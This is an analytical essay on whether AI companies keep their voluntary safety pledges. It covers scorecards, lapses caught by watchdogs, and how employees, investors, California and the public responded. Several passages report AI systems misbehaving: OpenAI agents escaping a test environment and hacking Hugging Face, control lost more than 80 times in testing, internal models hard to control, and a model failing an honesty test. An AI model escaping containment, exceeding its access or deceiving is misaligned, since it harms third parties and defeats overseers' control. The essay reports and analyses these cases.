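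The institute's views also give companies a way to dismiss a bad grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. Mistral complained to Axios that the approach penalises companies that let customers download models and add their own safeguards. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, said the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. That is plausible, but Tegmark has an interest in believing it, and xAI, which took part in earlier editions, did not respond to this one.

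A company's standing depends heavily on which scorecard its audience reads.

| Company | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Wang and colleagues, evidence to December 2024 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27% | 80% | C+ |
| Google | 21% | 77% | C |
| OpenAI | 17% | 83% | C |
| Meta | 5% | 67% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 3% | 73% | – |
| xAI | 3% | – | F |
| DeepSeek | 1% | – | F |

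Microsoft has 73% in one column and 3% in another because the two assessments asked different questions; the difference in dates can't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues asked whether companies had published evidence of doing what they promised in 2023, and much of that was easy. Stein-Perlman asked whether they were ready for models that might scheme or that foreign states might steal. A company can do well on the first question and very badly on the second, and it can choose which result to quote.

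### Lapses that outsiders caught

Scorecards come out too rarely to catch most lapses as they happen. Journalists and watchdog groups have caught them sooner, usually by checking a new model against the promise that covered it.

Google was late with the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its flagship model in the spring of 2025. The newsletter Obsolete reported that Google published no safety report for weeks and that the first one, in April, had few details. Google had promised the White House that it would report on significant new models. Wang and colleagues used seven indicators to score that promise, but none covers when the report came out, so a company could publish weeks after launch and still get full marks.

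A similar dispute arose on February 12, 2026, when Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Google told the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said that further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. This inference may be right, but Google's answers gave outsiders little they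 could check.

xAI missed a deadline outright. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework that consisted largely of placeholders. The fuller version came in August, which Gallagher counts as six months after the deadline xAI had set itself under the Seoul pledge. The new framework barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model is arguably more dangerous when it acts on its own, as coding models often do.

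This is the strongest of the cases because the framework named a test and set a numerical limit. Anyone who saw the score could tell that something was wrong. xAI could not dispute the result, so it had to argue about the scope of its rule. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just within the limit.

The lapse at Anthropic is harder to classify. In September 2023 the company promised to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. The definition was to include "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was approaching ASL-4. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, and Obsolete reported the same day that Anthropic's policy still lacked those tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the capabilities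 that would require ASL-4. That was true, but it did not explain why the tests were missing.

Anthropic had already dropped the commitment in its March revision, and it could also say that it had not reached ASL-3, since its ASL-3 safeguards were only a precaution. Going by the wording, Anthropic had revised the commitment rather than breached it. But according to Obsolete, the main version history did not flag the change, and readers had to open a linked markup of the old text to find it, so few people were likely to see it.

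### What outsiders cannot see

Most of these lapses came to light because a document was late, missing or contradicted an earlier one. Outsiders are much less likely to notice when a company publishes everything on time but behaves differently in private. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also has trouble telling a company with poor safety practices from one that merely discloses little.

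*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an analysis of companies' safety claims, judged that some companies' safeguards against misuse seemed adequate if switched on, but that it was "unclear whether they're implemented all the time". Similarly, Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that outsiders didn't know the results of companies' red-teaming or exactly what the companies were testing for.

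In the worked example from the first section, the pledge held when the chance that someone would notice a breach was 0.9 and failed when it was 0.5. The chance is probably near 0.9 for a missed publication date, because anyone can look for the document. It might be well below 0.5 if a company ran a weak red-teaming exercise or quietly switched off a classifier for some customers. The promises that matter most for safety tend to be the ones where a breach is hard to notice.

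Outside testers with access to the models could narrow the gap, but the institute's reviewers found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their outside testers. OpenAI also disclosed that external testing of its model finished only after "some period of broad internal use", too late to catch a problem that arose when its staff first used the model.

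Wang and colleagues suggest an easier remedy, in which companies publish a report six months after making a commitment on what they did to meet each part of it. Saying nothing would then count against them. They could also state in the report whether they changed anything because of the pledge, which a scorecard cannot establish. A company that was already red-teaming its models in 2022 would pass that part of a scorecard even if the promise had no effect.

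The number of scorecards also makes the checking look more independent than it is. Before starting AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman worked with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and six others on a 2023 review that found leading companies were not meeting the British government's best practices. The Future of Life Institute uses AI Lab Watch's records of companies' safety research and has had to update them itself since Stein-Perlman stopped. It takes its indicators for safety frameworks from another nonprofit, SaferAI. If one of these few people misses something or moves on, the others may not make up for it.

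Employees can see much of what outsiders can't. But by the institute's count, only two of the nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published a whistleblowing policy, and its reviewers found that OpenAI's record fell short of its policy. They criticised Meta most sharply, for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that stops people from criticising the company.

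## What employees, investors, governments and the public did when promises changed

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause is the best test so far of whether anyone punishes an AI company for going back on its word. Anthropic published the new policy itself, and most of the mainstream press, including the *Wall Street Journal*, described the company as retreating from its safety promises. Because the change was public, any penalty depended on whether people accepted Anthropic's reasons and what those who didn't could do about it.

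### Employees and the safety community

Researchers who are hard to replace can hurt an AI company by leaving, refusing work or talking to the press. At Anthropic, some of them had also vouched for the old policy. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Hubinger also thought there was a substantial chance that the policy would one day force a pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, set up a prediction market on that question, and by April 2026 the market probability was about zero.

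Anthropic employees had often assured the commenter Habryka that the policy was binding. Some had added that they were aiming for security that could withstand state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they couldn't achieve it.

After the change, Hubinger maintained that he had only said where the lines were, not that they would never move. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like" and had expected better prospects for regulation and coordination. Bowman's explanation is probably true. It also appeals to new information, which softened the public's judgement of presidents in Levendusky and Horowitz's experiments.

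Habryka has a less flattering explanation for why insiders went along with the change. He says people believed the policy was binding, which made it socially acceptable for safety-minded people to work at Anthropic, and the senior ones are now worth tens of millions of dollars or more. Researchers whose wealth is in the company's shares lose money if they damage the company, while voters have no such stake in a president.

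People outside the company were less forgiving. Another critic, who writes as aysja, called the change a broken promise that people had relied on, even in choosing their careers. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied that there was probably some truth in this, but was surprised how few specifics anyone had given about who promised what and who made plans because of it. His point is fair, and Habryka's account gives some specifics about who promised what. It is harder to establish who made plans based on those promises, since anyone who joined Anthropic because of the policy would have to criticise their employer in public to say so.

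Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should face some consequence for changing its policy, even if the change was right, because people had acted on its earlier promise and Anthropic had benefited from their trust. He says hardly anyone thinks Anthropic should pause purely because it once said it would. Habryka himself calls the old policy unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz also gives Anthropic credit for admitting that the promise was gone when it could have waited and broken it silently.

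In the simple model from the first section, an audience either excuses a breach or punishes it, so the model doesn't cover this position. Mowshowitz and Habryka accept the decision but still hold the broken promise against the company, by trusting its later promises less. Mowshowitz gives some weight to Anthropic's new commitments but won't treat them as binding, partly because something similar had happened before. Many people had the impression, some of them from employees, that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. After its models reached the frontier, the same people were told that it had never promised to hold back.

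Disbelief hurts a company only if it needs people to believe it again, and Anthropic may need that. In June 2026 it suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Rivals who watched Anthropic drop one promise to pause have reason to doubt another, although enforcement would make their doubts matter less. Anthropic also could not lose the trust of people who had never trusted it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had the slightest faith in the policy.

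By late 2026 many employees were worried, but mostly about the models, and their complaints could have arisen at a company that had never made a safety pledge. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that unreleased models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some wanted to stop training new models altogether, and employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

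This unease may still have had more effect than the anger over version 3.0. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and six days after the article Anthropic announced its training delay and its pause in releasing new models. The article itself is unlikely to be the cause, because Anthropic's reply to Axios already mentioned delaying a model's training for security. If staff pressure played a part, employees restrained the company even though it had made no promise they could hold it to.

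### Investors and customers

Investors do not seem to have withheld money from Anthropic on any scale after February, nor do customers seem to have taken their business elsewhere. Anthropic closed a funding round at a valuation of $380 billion on February 12, twelve days before its new policy took effect. On May 28 it announced another at $965 billion, according to techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

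These figures rule out a ruinous penalty, but they do not show that the revision cost Anthropic nothing, because nobody knows how fast the company would have grown if it had kept the promise. If the revision reduced the company's value by 5%, for example, the valuation in May would have been about $1,016 billion without it. Anthropic would have lost some $51 billion, and the overall rise of $585 billion would have hidden the loss.

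Customers who did mind had few stricter companies to turn to, since Anthropic's main rivals had also retreated from their promises to pause. Some investors may have liked the change, because a promise to stop training could limit the growth they were paying for. If they valued Anthropic more highly without the promise, the company was rewarded for going back on it.

Anthropic's quarter-over-quarter growth slowed to about 45% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this to a run of unpopular models, strong competition from OpenAI, problems with how one model retains customers' data, and perhaps the time of year. Mowshowitz had written at length about the broken promise and had every reason to include it among the causes, so its omission is mild evidence that customers did not leave because of it.

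Anthropic's share prospectus, published in October, suggests that the company values its reputation for safety. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that the company courts business customers by stressing its attention to safety. Anthropic also warns investors of "reputational harm" if its models develop faster than its safety measures. A company that markets itself on safety has a reputation to lose, as the theory of audience costs requires. But in the passages Ortutay quotes, the damage comes from accidents and misuse, including an accident at another company. Breaking a promise without an accident might do much less harm.

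Anthropic also told investors that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anyone who buys shares on those terms has little reason to be surprised when the company relaxes a promise in order to keep up. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and reads the prospectus as ruling out a unilateral slowdown. A month later the company unilaterally delayed a training run, so the prospectus was a poor guide to at least that decision.

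Shareholders who object to a change in safety policy can sell their shares, but they probably can't reverse the change. According to Mowshowitz, a special class of share will let the founders largely run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay. This protects the company equally from investors who want it to keep its promises and from those who want it to move faster.

### Governments

A government can turn a company's promise into a legal duty. California did so with the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish frameworks explaining how they assess and reduce risks, and then to follow them. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

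OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework under this law in May 2026. It promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each risk, it would assign the model a tier from one to three and apply the safeguards for that tier. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times, by releasing a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and then GPT-6 Astra without assigning tiers to any of them. Anyone can check whether tiers were assigned by reading the models' documentation.

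OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had evaluated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. It said the newer framework explains how its practices align with regulators' requirements. This answer might be adequate for cyberattacks, where there is a comparable rating, but not for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess. That gap is awkward because in July OpenAI's own agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

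Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much roughly every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, and a fine of this size would not trouble OpenAI either. The main difference between a legal penalty and an audience cost is that a court can impose a penalty even if the company is popular and no customer cares. An audience cost depends on people caring, and a company can reduce it by persuading them that it had a good reason for what it did.

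The fine is too small to outweigh the gain from releasing a valuable model, but the law can help with the other conditions. Investigators can demand documents that outsiders never see, which makes a hidden breach easier to detect. A court can also decide whether a breach took place, and customers and employees who would ignore a watchdog's complaint might respond to the court's finding.

SB 53 punishes companies for breaking their own rules, which gives them a reason to write undemanding ones. They may also put their more ambitious promises in a separate document from the one they write for regulators. OpenAI has two frameworks, and Anthropic lists a Frontier Compliance Framework next to its Responsible Scaling Policy. If the law covers only the compliance document, promises in the other document still depend on reputation.

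California does not appear to have acted on the Midas Project's allegation, but it has pursued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in August and served a subpoena on September 29 (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state sued on November 16 under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

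In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. He also alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies, and says it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices in question. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

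It is hard to say how much the broken assurances contributed to the suit. California could have made the public nuisance claim even if OpenAI had said nothing about safety, and without the attack there might have been no suit. The claim that OpenAI misled the public, however, depends on what the company had said. If that claim succeeds, a voluntary statement about safety could expose a company to losses far above SB 53's $1 million. That would make such statements more credible, but also give companies' lawyers a reason to advise saying less.

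The federal government punished Anthropic for keeping a restriction. In February 2026, the month of version 3.0, the company refused to allow every lawful government use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic on the designation in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld it in September (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

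Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, whoever wins in court. In this case, the government was an audience that wanted fewer restrictions and was willing to use its buying power to get them. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for standing firm, and has more hope for companies that take a stand when the issue arises than for promises to take one later.

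### The public

The most visible public protest against Anthropic came nine months after version 3.0. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers declare that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

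According to Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, the organisers charged that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, dropped its promise to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The broken promise was thus one reason among several, and for some signers it can hardly have been the main one. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed alongside Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They are unlikely to agree on whether Anthropic should pause, but both can object to a company that claims to be careful and races to build AI anyway.

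The signers also say that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". That isn't a fair description of version 3.0, which Anthropic announced and the national press covered. The phrase better fits the little-noticed revision of March 2025.

The organisers singled out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". Audience costs are supposed to work this way, since the company that gained most from its reputation has the most to lose. It also means a company can avoid this kind of criticism by never claiming to be careful.

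Any effect on Anthropic's finances is hard to measure. Its shares had not traded on an exchange before, so there is no earlier market price to compare with the first day's. Signing the statement was also close to cheap talk, because it did not commit anyone to stop using Claude, turn down a job at Anthropic or refuse to buy its shares.
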